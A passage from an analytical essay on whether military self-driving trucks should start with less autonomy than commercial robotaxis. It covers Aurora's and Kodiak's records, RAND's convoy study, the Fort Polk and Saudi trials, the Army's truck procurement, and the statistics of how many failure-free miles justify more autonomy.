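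Driverless trucks have much less of a record. Aurora, the American company that runs them between Texan cities, had about 20 on the road in September 2026. It had logged more than 3 million miles since 2021, most of them with a safety operator, according to a CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva, *Autonomous trucking company Aurora looks to accelerate toward profitability*. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* put the company's year-end target at 200 trucks. Federal regulators had just allowed trucks like Aurora's to use warning beacons on the cab instead of the triangles a driver would set out on the road. The Truck Safety Coalition, a campaign group, objected that the industry had released too little information to justify this. Another company, Kodiak, was still preparing its first driverless highway route, between Dallas and Houston, according to FleetOwner's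 *Autonomous notes*.

An army that wants supply trucks therefore can't rely on Waymo's record. The closest commercial counterpart to those trucks is a fleet of a few dozen that has only recently begun to drive without people.

### Rougher ground, and people who interfere

An army truck may have to drive without the lanes, kerbs, signs and maps that Waymo's cars have on city streets. *Stop following me! Army seeks safe path to truly autonomous vehicles* (Defense News, 2022) gives the lack of roads as one of the main reasons military vehicles have developed more slowly than self-driving taxis. Luber and Navas want the Pentagon to move much faster, but their paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, *The Road Ahead Is Unmanned* (2025), says that autonomous ground vehicles still struggle with rubble, soft soil, narrow alleys and overhangs, especially without active human supervision.

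Developers also have fewer examples to learn from. *Advancing Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents what it calls the largest and most diverse off-road driving dataset to date, but still describes the available datasets as limited in scale and variety of obstacles. Failures can involve ordinary objects. Bond (2025), in *DEVCOM Analysis Center*, reports the Center's concern that a vehicle might change course to avoid leaves because it can't tell them from a tree.

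In *What commercial autonomous technology can do for US Army modernization*, Joe Anderson and Don Burnette call it a myth that commercial autonomous vehicles need well-mapped roads and structured environments. They consider American highways as unpredictable as anything Army vehicles face. Anderson is a retired Army general, and Burnette runs Kodiak, which sells autonomous driving technology to the Army.

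Kodiak's history partly supports them. Its trucks carried sand through the oilfields of the Permian Basin, on private roads that Burnette classes as an unstructured setting, before the company was ready to run them driverless on a highway. So a missing lane marking isn't necessarily a serious obstacle. But if highways are harder than oilfield roads, success in the oilfields is weak evidence about a cratered street with civilians in it. The premise depends on how varied the conditions are, and a military truck that might go anywhere has to cope with far more variety than a sand truck.

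An enemy can choose the conditions a military system faces, which makes the problem different in kind. Deva Ramanan, a Carnegie Mellon researcher quoted by Defense News, noted that a vehicle has to work out how other things are moving, which is harder when an adversary is trying to prevent it. The enemy tactics Bond lists are deceptive road markings, camouflage that fools detection software, and tampering with the AI model.

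Suppose a truck can't recognise one kind of obstacle and, in peacetime, fails on the one trip in a thousand where it meets that obstacle by chance. An enemy who discovers this weakness can put the obstacle on every route, and the same truck's failure rate could approach 100%. Waymo's cars showed a weakness of this kind when they drove into construction zones, though nobody was trying to lure them there.

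The premise is a reason to distrust any record that comes only from peaceful conditions, and to keep a person who can intervene, provided that the enemy can't cut that person off. It doesn't show that the truck should have less autonomy, because an enemy can also ambush a human driver or jam the radio used to drive the truck remotely. Starting with less autonomy doesn't provide the missing evidence either, since a year of supervised driving in a training area also involves no enemy.

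### Small fleets and short tests

In December 2023 the U.S. Army's *Prototyping agreements awarded for Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System* announced an order for four prototype self-driving trucks from each vendor, with options for 41 in all. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, cites Bloomberg's estimate that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco. Bloomberg's figures for all the cities add up to more than 3,600.

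Even if all 41 trucks drove 100 miles every day, which is generous for prototypes, they would cover about 370,000 miles in a quarter. Waymo covers about 50 million in the same time, a distance that would take the trucks roughly 33 years.

Luber and Navas would answer that the Army has small fleets because it places small orders. By the end of fiscal year 2028, they want at least 250 vehicles of each class the services are now developing. The Army originally planned to have 300 autonomous trucks in service in 2025, according to Axios' *The Army steps up its pace on self-driving cars* (2019). It tried to field them sooner by cutting 45 requirements to 15, partly because it wanted real-world miles. A larger order would help, but 250 trucks driving 100 miles a day each would still need more than five years to cover as many miles as Waymo did in one quarter.

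A quicker remedy is to use data that companies already have. Burnette told investors that Kodiak's models all learn from the same core data and then adapt to highways or rough ground. This is good reason to expect commercial software to learn army driving faster than software that starts from nothing. But miles that help software learn aren't automatically evidence that it is safe somewhere else, because a million miles on a Texas highway can't establish how often the same truck's software would misidentify a ditch as a shadow on rough ground.

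Staging can even make the shortage of evidence worse. If the Army divides 370,000 miles evenly among four stages, each allowing its trucks to do different things, it has fewer than 100,000 miles for each. Officials can carry some evidence from one stage to the next, but they have to justify doing so.

Time also limits testing. Mortin (2026), in *Department of War Overhauls Acquisition to Speed New Technology to Troops*, describes organisations shortening their schedules and reducing tests of complete systems. He thinks they can compensate with component tests, simulation and Bayesian statistics, which could reduce physical testing by 60% or more. Bayesian methods start with an estimate from earlier data and update it with new results, so engineers need fewer new tests if the earlier data are relevant.

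If Mortin is right about self-driving vehicles, the shortage of test time matters much less. The saving in test time seems plausible for brakes of a type that the Army has used for years, but less so for driving software on unfamiliar ground, where the Army lacks relevant earlier data. Mortin's most detailed example is a circuit card, for which a simulation predicted more than 300 component failures and a redesign reduced displacement by about 80%. Engineers understand the physics of a vibrating card far better than how a neural network will respond to smoke.

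The commercial record supports a lower start better than these arguments do. Aurora drove most of its first 3 million miles with a person at the wheel. According to El Español, when Waymo expands to a new place, such as Madrid, where it plans to launch in 2027, human drivers first map the streets and then the company runs tests with specialists. Waymo has 271 million driverless miles and still reduces its cars' autonomy when it moves to new streets. An army that put soldiers in the cabs of its first automated trucks would start roughly where Waymo and Aurora did, though below where they are now.

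A military buyer might still waste time by repeating work its supplier has done. If its truck will run on the same Texas highway as Aurora's, in the same weather and with similar equipment, the buyer has little reason to start over. In C4ISRNET's *US Army eyes new ways to evaluate autonomous vehicles*, an official on the Army's robotic combat vehicle programme hoped to save effort by adopting civilian testing standards.

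### Graver errors, and soldiers who could catch them

Anderson and Burnette point out that when a commercial vehicle can't cope, it can stop safely, pull over, return to base or ask a person for remote help. A taxi that stops in a quiet street is mostly a nuisance, but a truck that stops in a convoy under attack may expose everyone behind it, which is one reason RAND wanted soldiers to stay on board. The usual commercial response may therefore be wrong for a convoy, and the software needs a different one that nobody has tested in taxis.

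Other mistakes are more serious. Luber and Navas mention an injured soldier lying in a vehicle's path, and errors that kill friendly troops. If the vehicle carries a gun or ammunition, a mistake that would cause only minor damage with a taxi could kill a platoon.

But an error by a military system isn't necessarily grave. Waymo's cars carry passengers, including children, while a driverless water truck carries nobody. If it gets stuck in an empty desert, the army may lose a truck and some water. Without automation, a soldier has to drive that truck and may die in an ambush, so waiting for better evidence also carries risk. The argument that military errors are graver is therefore strong for systems that handle weapons or explosives or drive on crowded roads, but weak for trucks that carry water through empty desert.

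Armies have an advantage over commercial operators because they already pay people who could supervise. Bank of America estimates that Aurora's service costs about $0.85 per mile, against $1.30 for a driver's wages and benefits. A customer that kept a driver in the cab would pay for both, so commercial operators have a strong reason to remove the driver as soon as they can. An army in peacetime can put the drivers it already employs in the cab for a year of exercises without much extra expense.

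That advantage shrinks in war, when the system is meant to spare those soldiers. Luber and Navas describe a "one robot, two soldiers" problem, in which operating a robot takes more human effort than it saves, and say it has appeared in several field experiments. In a 2022 Army experiment at Fort Hood, a safety observer followed every robotic combat vehicle. Lt. Col. Chris Orlowski, who managed the programme, told Defense News that the Army needed to move away from this.

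The available people may also lack training in supervising autonomous vehicles. A good truck driver isn't necessarily good at watching a machine drive, and according to Luber and Navas, the military has no standard simulations or exercises to prepare units for working with these vehicles. So the premise works best for trials at home, with soldiers the army has trained to supervise.

### The case for buying commercial autonomy at scale

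Luber and Navas call for an "Autonomy First" policy. They argue that private investment has made self-driving technology mature enough for realistic deployment. The Pentagon, they say, spends years developing special hardware and treats software as secondary, so the technology has moved on by the time a programme delivers. They also worry about China, where nearly a fifth of new passenger cars already have high-level driving automation and the government coordinates civilian and military development.

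The proposed remedy would first halt new programmes for ground vehicles without autonomy. Every ground autonomy programme would start by evaluating commercial software, and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, would maintain a list of approved suppliers. Any class of vehicle that failed to reach 250 units by the end of fiscal year 2028 would face a review and lose its place in the next budget proposal. Pilot units would try hundreds of vehicles in the field while military schools revised their training and doctrine.

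Luber and Navas oppose "bare bones" autonomy. Their example is the Common Tactical Truck, which the Army planned to field from 2028 with cameras, sensors and digital connections that would let it accept autonomy later. They consider this too slow and not autonomous enough, though an advocate of staging might consider it a sensible first version.

Anderson and Burnette make a related case from the history of leader-follower convoys, in which automated trucks follow one that a person drives. They acknowledge that this was a major innovation, but argue that commercial developers have since "leapfrogged" many defence-funded efforts and no longer need a lead vehicle. Although the convoy design is meant to protect soldiers, it gives the enemy an obvious target, because disabling the lead truck could endanger the whole convoy. Commercial software would keep improving through daily driving on American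 roads, and the Army would receive the updates.

These writers have a stake in the matter. Burnette's company would benefit directly. Clif Luber worked on proposals at Anduril, a defence technology company, and was an intern at the office that he and Navas would put in charge of the list of suppliers. Their arguments still deserve an answer, especially the claim that partial autonomy can be the worst choice because it adds a machine to look after without removing the people. The calculations for the outpost robot showed that most of the benefit may come only when nobody has to accompany the vehicle.

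This is a reason to want full autonomy, but it doesn't show that the Army can buy it. Luber and Navas themselves write that AI models are often brittle in rare situations and that realistic combat data are scarce. An order for 250 vehicles would eventually produce data, but those data wouldn't help the first vehicles recognise a half-buried mine. The commercial "leapfrog" has happened on public roads, and Waymo's record is much stronger now than when Anderson and Burnette wrote, but that record is weaker evidence about places where Waymo doesn't operate.

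The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Luber and Navas accept autonomy kits on existing vehicles as an interim step, suggest deployments on the US southern border because conditions there are more controlled, and demand a rigid safety case. An army could follow all of that advice and still begin with soldiers in the cabs. Who writes the software and what the army lets it do are separate decisions. The US Army has already gone to commercial start-ups for software to drive its squad vehicles, according to Army Times' *Army picks 3 startups to fast-track self-driving squad vehicle*. That choice does not commit it to a particular level of supervision.

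### Which applications the argument fits

A military system could "start lower" than a commercial one in several ways, and the reasons for doing so support different ones. Rough ground, hostile interference and scarce data are reasons to approve a vehicle for fewer conditions. The risk of grave errors is a reason to limit its speed, cargo or weapons. The presence of trained soldiers makes closer supervision practical. None of these alone is a reason to automate fewer parts of the driving, so an army could start lower than Waymo just by confining a driverless truck to one fenced road.

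Some military tasks are also much easier than taxi driving. Consider a vehicle that moves pallets around a guarded depot at 10 km/h. Its braking distance is

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $v$ is its speed and $a$ its deceleration. At 5 metres per second squared, it stops within about 0.8 metres, compared with 19 metres at 50 km/h. It can afford to brake for every leaf, because an unnecessary stop costs a few seconds and nobody is shooting at it. If the army keeps pedestrians off the route as well, the software has little left to misunderstand.

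| Application | Nearest commercial counterpart | Main difference | Should it start lower? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving pallets in a guarded depot | Trucks on private industrial roads | Lower speed, controlled access | Probably not |
| Peacetime deliveries on a highway | Driverless freight trucks | Military loads, possibly in convoy | Only where vehicle, load or route differs |
| Deliveries near a front line | None close | Craters, jamming and ambushes | In most respects, if supervision is possible |
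| Armed scouting ahead of tanks | None | The same dangers, plus a weapon | Yes, especially for the weapon |

These judgements follow from the premises, but nobody has tested them by comparing programmes that started with low autonomy to similar ones that started with high autonomy. They also depend on the conditions staying as described. If soldiers begin to take a short cut across the depot at night, the pallet carrier will be working in harder conditions than it was approved for.

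For deliveries near the front, the condition in the last column is the difficult part. The army has good reasons to want a human in charge there, but that person must either sit in the vehicle, where the enemy can hit them, or reach it through a link the enemy can break.

### When less autonomy is more dangerous

Teleoperation makes every driving decision depend on communications, even though it looks like the cautious choice because a person makes those decisions. Hills and buildings can block a radio signal, and an enemy can jam it. At 30 km/h a vehicle travels about 8 metres per second, so with a half-second delay it goes 4 metres before the operator's command to brake takes effect. If the link fails for three seconds, the vehicle travels 25 metres with nobody driving, unless it can stop automatically.

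Ukrainian and Russian ground robots have both had communication problems. Luber and Navas report that many Ukrainian robots, particularly those that volunteers and start-ups developed quickly, rely on direct human control and can lose contact when the Russians jam them. In Syria, Russia's Uran-9, a heavily armed robotic vehicle, had communication breakdowns, a limited operating range and weapon malfunctions. If a robot stops within sight of the enemy, soldiers may have to leave it there or go and get it.

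The hypothetical outpost robot reduces soldiers' exposure only if it fails on fewer than a quarter of its trips, because soldiers have to recover it when it fails. If jamming stops a teleoperated version on three trips in ten, the soldiers would be less exposed if they drove themselves. If a more autonomous version could drive itself out of the jammed area on two-thirds of those occasions, it would fail on only one trip in ten, and recoveries would expose soldiers for a third as long in total. This probably understates the difference, because jamming tends to be worst near the enemy, where recovery is most dangerous.

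More autonomy brings its own weaknesses. An enemy can jam or imitate satellite navigation signals, and can detect the laser and radar sensors that a self-driving vehicle uses to sense its surroundings. A commander who wants to stay hidden may have to switch those sensors off and rely on the vehicle's cameras alone. Some vehicles can navigate by camera without satellite signals, though dust, smoke and rain make that harder.

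One alternative is a cable. Operators can control Ukraine's Zmiy, a tracked robot that can carry up to 500 kilograms, through an optical fibre, which a radio jammer can't affect. The fibre can still snag or break, and its length limits how far the robot can go. The Zmiy also has autonomous navigation.

A safety operator in the cab doesn't need a communications link. When a unit has to move supplies through heavy jamming, an automated truck with a soldier on board can therefore be safer for the people around it than a teleoperated one. But that soldier is as exposed as any driver, so the choice between these two forms of low autonomy shifts risk between the soldier and the people nearby.

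The Army's prototype trucks are meant to travel in convoys, follow set waypoints and accept teleoperation. In principle, a truck that lost contact with its operator could continue along the waypoints, stop, or turn back to where the link last worked. Each response is right in some places and dangerous in others, and the truck has to carry it out while nobody can correct it. An army that starts with teleoperation where it expects jamming therefore needs evidence about unsupervised driving from the first day.

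## Automated supply convoys as a test of the idea

The US Army became interested in automated convoys early in the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, when roadside bombs were killing the soldiers and civilians who drove and guarded its trucks. By 2020 it had worked on the idea for 15 years without fully committing to it, according to vLex's *Automating Army Convoys*, a short notice of a RAND study. Since then, soldiers have tried automated trucks in Louisiana, California and Saudi Arabia, and the Army has chosen a company to supply the next ones. That is enough history to check whether experience with limited automation led the Army to allow more.

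### How a truck follows its leader

In leader-follower driving, a driver and a truck commander ride in the lead truck, and the trucks behind copy its path. Army Times describes the lead truck as dropping a trail of electronic "breadcrumbs" that sensors on the followers pick up. Each breadcrumb in effect records where the leader has been, so a follower needs no route of its own. A drive-by-wire kit lets the follower's computer operate the throttle, brakes and steering.

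A follower also has to detect anything that has changed since the leader passed, using radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. C4ISRNET's *Oshkosh robot trucks could roll out to the Army by 2020* (2018) describes a kit that combined a forward camera with the forward radar so that the radar could identify a vehicle ahead with more confidence. The camera system could also detect pedestrians and recognise signs. Army Times reports, however, that the trucks don't stop at stop signs or turn left by themselves. They do whatever the leader does, so in traffic the lead driver would have to find a gap long enough for the whole column.

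If something blocks a follower truck, a soldier on board can take over, drive round the obstacle and return to the route. If nobody is on board, a soldier has to walk back to the truck or drive it by remote control.

A follower that loses contact with its leader can still follow the breadcrumbs it has already collected. At 40 km/h, a truck 50 metres behind the leader has about four and a half seconds of known path left, and one 200 metres behind has 18 seconds. After that it must stop or find its own way, which is the difficult job that following was supposed to make unnecessary. If a truck in the middle of the column stops, every truck behind it has to stop too, while the leader may drive on.

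The benefit depends heavily on how many trucks follow each leader. *The Future is now at JRTC* (Johnson, Rothblatt and Overton, 2021) gives the number as four and projects nine only in the 2030s. Johnson commanded the company testing the trucks. A year later, a sergeant from that company said one leader could control up to nine, according to Aerotech News' *Autonomous vehicles make debut at the National Training Center* (2022).

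### RAND's case for keeping a soldier in each truck

Shawn McKay and his colleagues at an Army-sponsored RAND centre published *Automating Army Convoys* in January 2020. They looked for uses of automated trucks that seemed workable within one to five years, examined the technical and tactical risks, and compared the number of soldiers at risk with the number in a current convoy, which has two soldiers in each truck.

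| Concept | Who rides in the trucks | Fewer soldiers at risk | RAND's view in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally manned | A crew in the lead truck and one soldier in each follower | 28% | Ready for cities and highways |
| Partially unmanned | A crew in the lead truck only | 37% | Several years away, even on highways |
| Fully automated | Nobody | 78% | The technology did not exist |

RAND recommended the minimally manned convoy as a step toward the partially unmanned one, because a soldier in the cab can keep driving when the automation stops. According to RAND's summary, reproduced in UNDEF's *Automatización de columnas de vehículos militares*, the Army could also collect soldiers' feedback on the minimally manned trucks over a long period and use it to improve the next version. The recommendation is one of the clearest for staged autonomy in any military vehicle, although RAND presented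 it mainly as a way to manage risk.

By RAND's figures, the bridge provides 28 of the 37 percentage points the Army would gain from unmanned followers, or about three quarters. This is surprising, because removing one soldier from a two-person cab should give half the benefit of removing both.

Rough arithmetic suggests why. Suppose 20 trucks carry 40 soldiers, and full automation removes all 40 but none of the convoy's escorts. If those 40 are 78% of the convoy, it has about 51 soldiers, 11 of them escorts. A 37% reduction would then remove about 19 soldiers, the crews of fewer than ten trucks. With four followers to a leader, 16 trucks would be empty, removing 32 soldiers, or 63% of the convoy. RAND's partially unmanned convoy therefore seems to include more crewed trucks than the Army's later design, or more escorts. The U.S. Army's *Autonomous Vehicles* describes a 20-vehicle convoy that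 shrinks from 40 soldiers to two, but this 95% cut is possible only if there are no escorts and one leader can manage 19 followers.

The apparent value of using minimally manned convoys as a bridge depends on the ratio chosen. Suppose unmanned follower trucks are three years away and the Army is planning for ten. If it waits for them, then at RAND's figures it cuts exposure by 37% for seven years, avoiding about 2.6 years' worth of exposure at the present rate. If it uses minimally manned convoys in the meantime, it avoids about 3.4 years' worth. Minimal manning for all ten years would avoid 2.8, slightly more than waiting.

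With four followers to a leader, minimal manning would cut exposure by 31% and empty followers would cut it by 63%. Waiting for empty followers would then save 4.4 years' worth of exposure, while adopting minimal manning and never moving beyond it would save only 3.1. Minimal manning is still worth adopting as an interim step, but only if the Army eventually moves to empty followers.

Supply convoys suit staged autonomy better than the outpost robot did. Keeping a safety operator on board the robot for the whole trip eliminated its benefit. In a truck that starts with two soldiers, automation can replace one and leave the other to take over if needed, so even modest automation may be worth having.

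### What the percentages leave out

One soldier can drive a truck without any automation, so the system's benefit is only what it adds to a soldier driving alone. Choi, in *Automating Army Convoys*, quotes McKay as saying that the technology could manage enough of the driving for one soldier to suffice. That is plausible for a long haul, since a lone driver would tire and Army Times puts some convoy operations at up to 17 hours. But RAND expected the remaining soldiers to have more to think about, and said success would depend heavily on how well the truck relayed what its sensors had detected and warned the soldier. Whether a person can stay attentive in that job is a separate problem.

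RAND's percentages reflect the number of soldiers in a convoy but not their time on the road. A minimally manned convoy has 28% fewer soldiers, so if it takes 39% longer than an ordinary one, the total hours of exposure are about the same (0.72 × 1.39 ≈ 1). Slow trucks, frequent halts or extra escorts could therefore cancel the benefit. In the 20-truck example, minimal manning removes about 14 soldiers at RAND's figures, but five more escort vehicles with three soldiers each would add 15.

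The Army also wants to move more cargo. RAND's minimally manned convoy would raise soldiers' productivity by 38%, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Metal (Boots) On The Ground*. Apart from rounding, this looks like the same saving expressed differently, because delivering the same cargo with 28% fewer soldiers means 39% more cargo per soldier. If the Army uses the soldiers it saves to run more convoys, it will move more cargo, but total exposure will stay the same.

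That conflict is real, because Johnson and her co-authors write that the Army is developing the technology to keep trucks running around the clock while crews take turns to rest, not to shrink truck companies. The Army's goal for the successor programme is 50% more sustained throughput. If it met that goal by running 50% more convoys, total exposure by RAND's figures would be 8% higher than today with minimal manning, and only about 5% lower with empty followers. Each tonne would still reach the troops at less risk, which may be what a commander short of ammunition cares about.

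### Fort Polk

The Army called its trial programme Expedient Leader Follower. In September 2020 the Army equipped all 60 trucks of the 41st Transportation Company, at Fort Polk in Louisiana, for a planned one-year demonstration. The trucks were Palletized Load Systems, heavy vehicles that can load and unload their own cargo platforms. The programme later grew to 80 trucks. Congress authorised $7.6 million for testing in fiscal 2022, about a tenth of what it authorised that year for the Robotic Combat Vehicle, an uncrewed scout.

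The trial collected soldiers' opinions effectively. Each month, the company went on a training mission of three to five days and gave the engineers feedback. The soldiers asked for grid lines on their teleoperation screens and got them 90 days later. A separate team collected data to decide how the Army should change its motor transport manual and its training.

But the company did little automated driving. By the time it went to the National Training Center in the California desert in April 2022, its trucks had covered 281,551 miles. They drove only 6,162 of those miles with a safety driver monitoring the automation and 2,115 with nobody on board, according to Aerotech News. Soldiers presumably drove the other 97% manually. The unmanned miles averaged about 35 per truck. In California, the trucks added nearly 200 unmanned miles and another 200 with passengers who didn't operate them.

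These trucks did advance a stage in one sense, since some of them ran with no one aboard. The published mileage doesn't show whether the supervised driving justified that step. Officials would also need to know how often the safety drivers took over, on what terrain, and what would have happened if they hadn't. The distances may also be too short to prove anything, since 2,115 miles would be a small sample even for an ordinary passenger car.

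The Army was already planning well beyond this trial. According to Johnson and colleagues, it would activate four more truck companies in fiscal 2023 and fully equip all six, which at 60 trucks each would have meant 360 automated trucks. It would also make other truck models ready for the kit from 2027. The plan called for no one aboard the follower trucks from the start, so it skipped the interim step RAND had recommended a year earlier. It also tied expansion to dates and didn't state a level of performance that the trucks had to reach first.

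In 2023 the Army instead began to wind the programme down and returned trucks to the fleet without their automation. Breaking Defense's *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping* (2025) reports that it now wanted to find a commercial system. That was a reasonable decision if the aim was to get better software, but the six-company expansion never began.

### Speed bumps in Saudi Arabia

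Some of the trucks drove on Saudi highways in spring 2024, when the Army was already retiring the system. They ran well enough until their radar or lidar detected something like a speed bump or a bridge. The software registered it as an obstacle, and the truck either stopped or dropped out of robotic mode, according to Breaking Defense's *Frustrations mount over Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle autonomy, acquisition approach*.

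Capt. Nathan Amos, who was responsible for transport vehicles at the Army's command for the Middle East, said the software had a lot of bugs. The trucks had to travel at lower speeds, with escort vehicles and a safety operator behind the wheel at all times. Amos thought there would have been fewer errors if the software and hardware had been in sync, and he still saw potential to save lives. A Marine colonel at the exercise called the system "not the most amazing technological breakthrough ever" but thought it was moving in the right direction.

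Three years earlier, Johnson and her co-authors had written that the trucks had already shown they could drive on any surface and in any conditions as if each had a full crew. That claim should have covered speed bumps, which are common. Perhaps the Army's in-house software had changed too much between the trials for the earlier result to apply, or the Louisiana routes included too little of what the trucks met in Saudi Arabia. Either would be a reason not to treat a good result in one place as approval for another.

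The fault is also harder to fix than it sounds, because a truck that ignores low shapes on the road will cross speed bumps but may also cross a fallen crate or a person lying down. Engineers can reduce false alarms by accepting more missed obstacles, but in a driverless truck a missed obstacle is much worse than a false alarm. Leader-follower driving offers a partial solution, because the lead truck has usually just driven over the same bump. Software that took this into account could ignore objects that were there when the leader passed and react to new ones. After the Saudi runs, the engineers were refining the rules for when a truck should stop or hand over control to a person.

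The Saudi trial was sensibly staged. The Army had run trucks without anyone aboard on its own training grounds, and it put a person back at the wheel when it moved them to foreign highways. That person took over a truck that would otherwise have been stranded. The convoy did badly by RAND's measure, though, because slow speeds and escorts cancel the saving. If the Army had to protect every operational convoy like that, it would do better to drive the trucks manually.

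### A new programme with the same abilities

In December 2023 the Army awarded $14.8 million to Carnegie Robotics, Neya Systems and Robotic Research (now Forterra) under the Autonomous Tactical Vehicle System, which it later renamed the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System. Each company was to build four prototype trucks for demonstrations in fiscal 2024. According to the Army, up to two companies would then enter formal tests, each with two more trucks. The winner would add 35 trucks to its existing six, enough to equip a first unit.

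Each of these phases ends with a choice of supplier. None includes a decision on whether to remove safety operators or allow driving on new kinds of road. The Army could still make such decisions separately, but as planned, the competition grows from four trucks to 41 without any change in what a truck is allowed to do.

By autumn 2024 only Carnegie and Forterra remained in the competition. In February 2025 officials planned to give soldiers prototypes at an exercise in California and then in the 3rd Infantry Division, with formal testing to begin that summer. But Congress hadn't passed a defence budget, and Roaten reported in *Budget delays to impact US Army Autonomous Transport Vehicle system fielding* that stopgap funding was making it harder for the Army to field the trucks. Maj. Gen. Michelle Donahue, who headed the Army's logistics command, warned that fielding might take 24 months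 instead of 12 to 18, according to Breaking Defense.

The target date then shifted. Officials expected the first trucks in fiscal 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Army Aims To Begin Fielding First Autonomous Logistics Trucks In FY ‘27*. A later schedule put the first prototypes in early fiscal 2028, according to Defense Daily's *Army To Pick Autonomy Provider For PLS Trucks This Summer*. After choosing Carnegie, the Army aimed to give prototypes to a unit by the middle of fiscal 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks*. If it meets that target, the first unit will receive them in spring 2027, six and a half years after Fort Polk got its kits.

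On 18 May 2026 the Army announced that it intended to award a ten-year production contract, and three days later it invited only Carnegie to submit a proposal. The notice in GovernmentContracts' *Autonomous Transport Vehicle System (ATV-S)* (2026) lists the same three modes as the prototypes: convoy driving, teleoperation and waypoint navigation. Soldiers of the 41st Transportation Company trained on trucks with much the same modes in October 2021, so the list has barely changed in five years.

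The new trucks may well be much better at all three modes. Donahue said she expected waypoint driving on "varied and unpredictable routes", which is far more demanding than waypoint driving on an empty range. But an official can't learn from a list of modes which kind of waypoint driving a truck can do, or whether a soldier has to be in the cab.

### Whether the low level led to a higher one

The convoys tested staged autonomy only in part, because the Army never reached the point of judging whether the record at one level of autonomy justified moving to the next. The Fort Polk company progressed from supervised trucks to a small amount of unmanned driving, and the Army learned what soldiers wanted from the controls. It then ended the programme before expanding it to a second company on the planned scale, and started again with other firms' software. The Saudi results came too late to have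 influenced that decision.

It is fair to say that the Army didn't try staging, since it skipped RAND's bridge, planned its expansion by date and drove only 3% of its miles with the automation in charge. But there is also a problem with the idea itself. The Fort Polk trial lasted more than a year, and by the time it had produced a usable record, the Army thought it could buy something better. If a stage takes three years and software becomes outdated in three, an army may repeat the first stage indefinitely unless it shortens its stages or finds a way to carry evidence over from one supplier's software to the next.

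The truck survived better than any other part of the effort. *Palletized Load System A2 vehicles ordered by U.S. Army from Oshkosh Defense* (Taylor, October 2025) reported an $89 million order for a new version, along with kits and installation. The new truck has built-in electronic controls to support autonomous operation, whichever company provides the software. The Army can therefore change the software without rebuilding the truck, though it still has to test the two together.

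Under Project Sustainment, another Army effort, American Rheinmetall has a two-year contract to deliver four uncrewed vehicles that carry supplies to companies near the front. According to New Atlas' *US Army backs stealthy robotic trucks to transform military logistics*, trucks of this family will have no cab or manual steering and will be cheap enough to risk under fire. Shephard Media's *AUSA 2026* (2026) called the project the largest opportunity in a market with few concrete ones. Trucks without a cab can't start out with a soldier at the wheel, so their makers have to collect early evidence another way, perhaps with a safety operator in a vehicle behind.

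The other effort covers the ordinary cars, vans and trucks that move people and supplies around bases. Trials began at Fort Benning, Georgia, on 4 November 2026, with five teams of companies competing there and at Fort Hood in Texas. According to El Cronista's *Robotaxis could be coming to US Army bases*, people drive the vehicles for the first few weeks to map the approved routes. The vehicles then drive themselves with a safety driver on board, and after that stage they might run with no one inside. The routes avoid the airfield and the base's ammunition storage areas.

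## How much testing justifies a step up

The trucks at Fort Polk drove 2,115 miles with nobody on board. Suppose a new truck, also empty, drives 2,000 miles without a failure, and an official has to decide whether it may do more. A truck that fails once every 2,000 miles on average would still have a 37% chance of producing that record. The official can use statistics to work out which failure rates the record makes implausible and how far the truck is likely to go before it fails.

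### What a clean record rules out

In the simplest model, every mile has the same small probability of failure, $p$, whatever happened on the miles before. The chance of driving $T$ miles without a failure is then

$$(1-p)^T \approx e^{-pT}.$$

If the truck fails once in 100 miles on average, its chance of 2,000 clean miles is about two in a billion, so the official can dismiss that possibility. At one failure in 1,000 miles the chance is 13.5%, which is too high to dismiss. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. Setting $e^{-pT} = 0.05$ gives

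$$p = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T},$$

so 2,000 clean miles rule out only failure rates worse than about one in 670 miles. This limit is the 95% upper confidence bound.

The 95% means that a truck with a failure rate worse than one in 670 would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record. If the army tested a hundred such trucks, it could expect to pass up to five of them. The 95% is not the probability that this truck's failure rate is better than one in 670, though it's easy to misread it that way.

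The test also rejects many good trucks. One that fails every 2,000 miles on average is three times better than the limit, but it has a 63% chance of failing at least once during the test. To have a 90% chance of finishing without a failure, it would have to average about 19,000 miles between failures. Testers can make the test fairer by allowing a failure or two and driving further. With one failure the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3. A truck that failed once would need about 3,200 miles in total to support the same claim. The testers have to choose the rule beforehand, because if they can extend the test whenever they dislike the result, the chance of passing a truck that doesn't meet the limit can exceed 5%.

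The army also has to decide what counts as a failure. The outpost robot was worth using if it got stranded on fewer than a quarter of its trips, and 11 trips without a stranding would be enough to show that. To show that the robot injures somebody on fewer than one trip in a thousand, the army would need about 3,000 trips without an injury, or more than eight years of nightly deliveries.

### Where 275 million miles comes from

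Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report from 2016, applies the same calculation to deaths on American roads. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a developer would need

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

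Less serious accidents are more common, so the developer can rule out a bad rate sooner. The last column below applies the calculation to the 41 trucks the US Army may buy as prototypes, assuming each drives 100 miles a day.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed | Time for 41 trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 184 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 2.6 years |
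| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | About 1 year |

These are minimum distances because they assume that the vehicles have no such accidents. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the developer has to observe about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars really are 20% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculate that a developer would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it.

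Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are now close to the smallest of these distances. They would support the claim only if they involved no deaths and neither the software nor the mix of roads changed much during that driving, but Waymo has kept adding cities.

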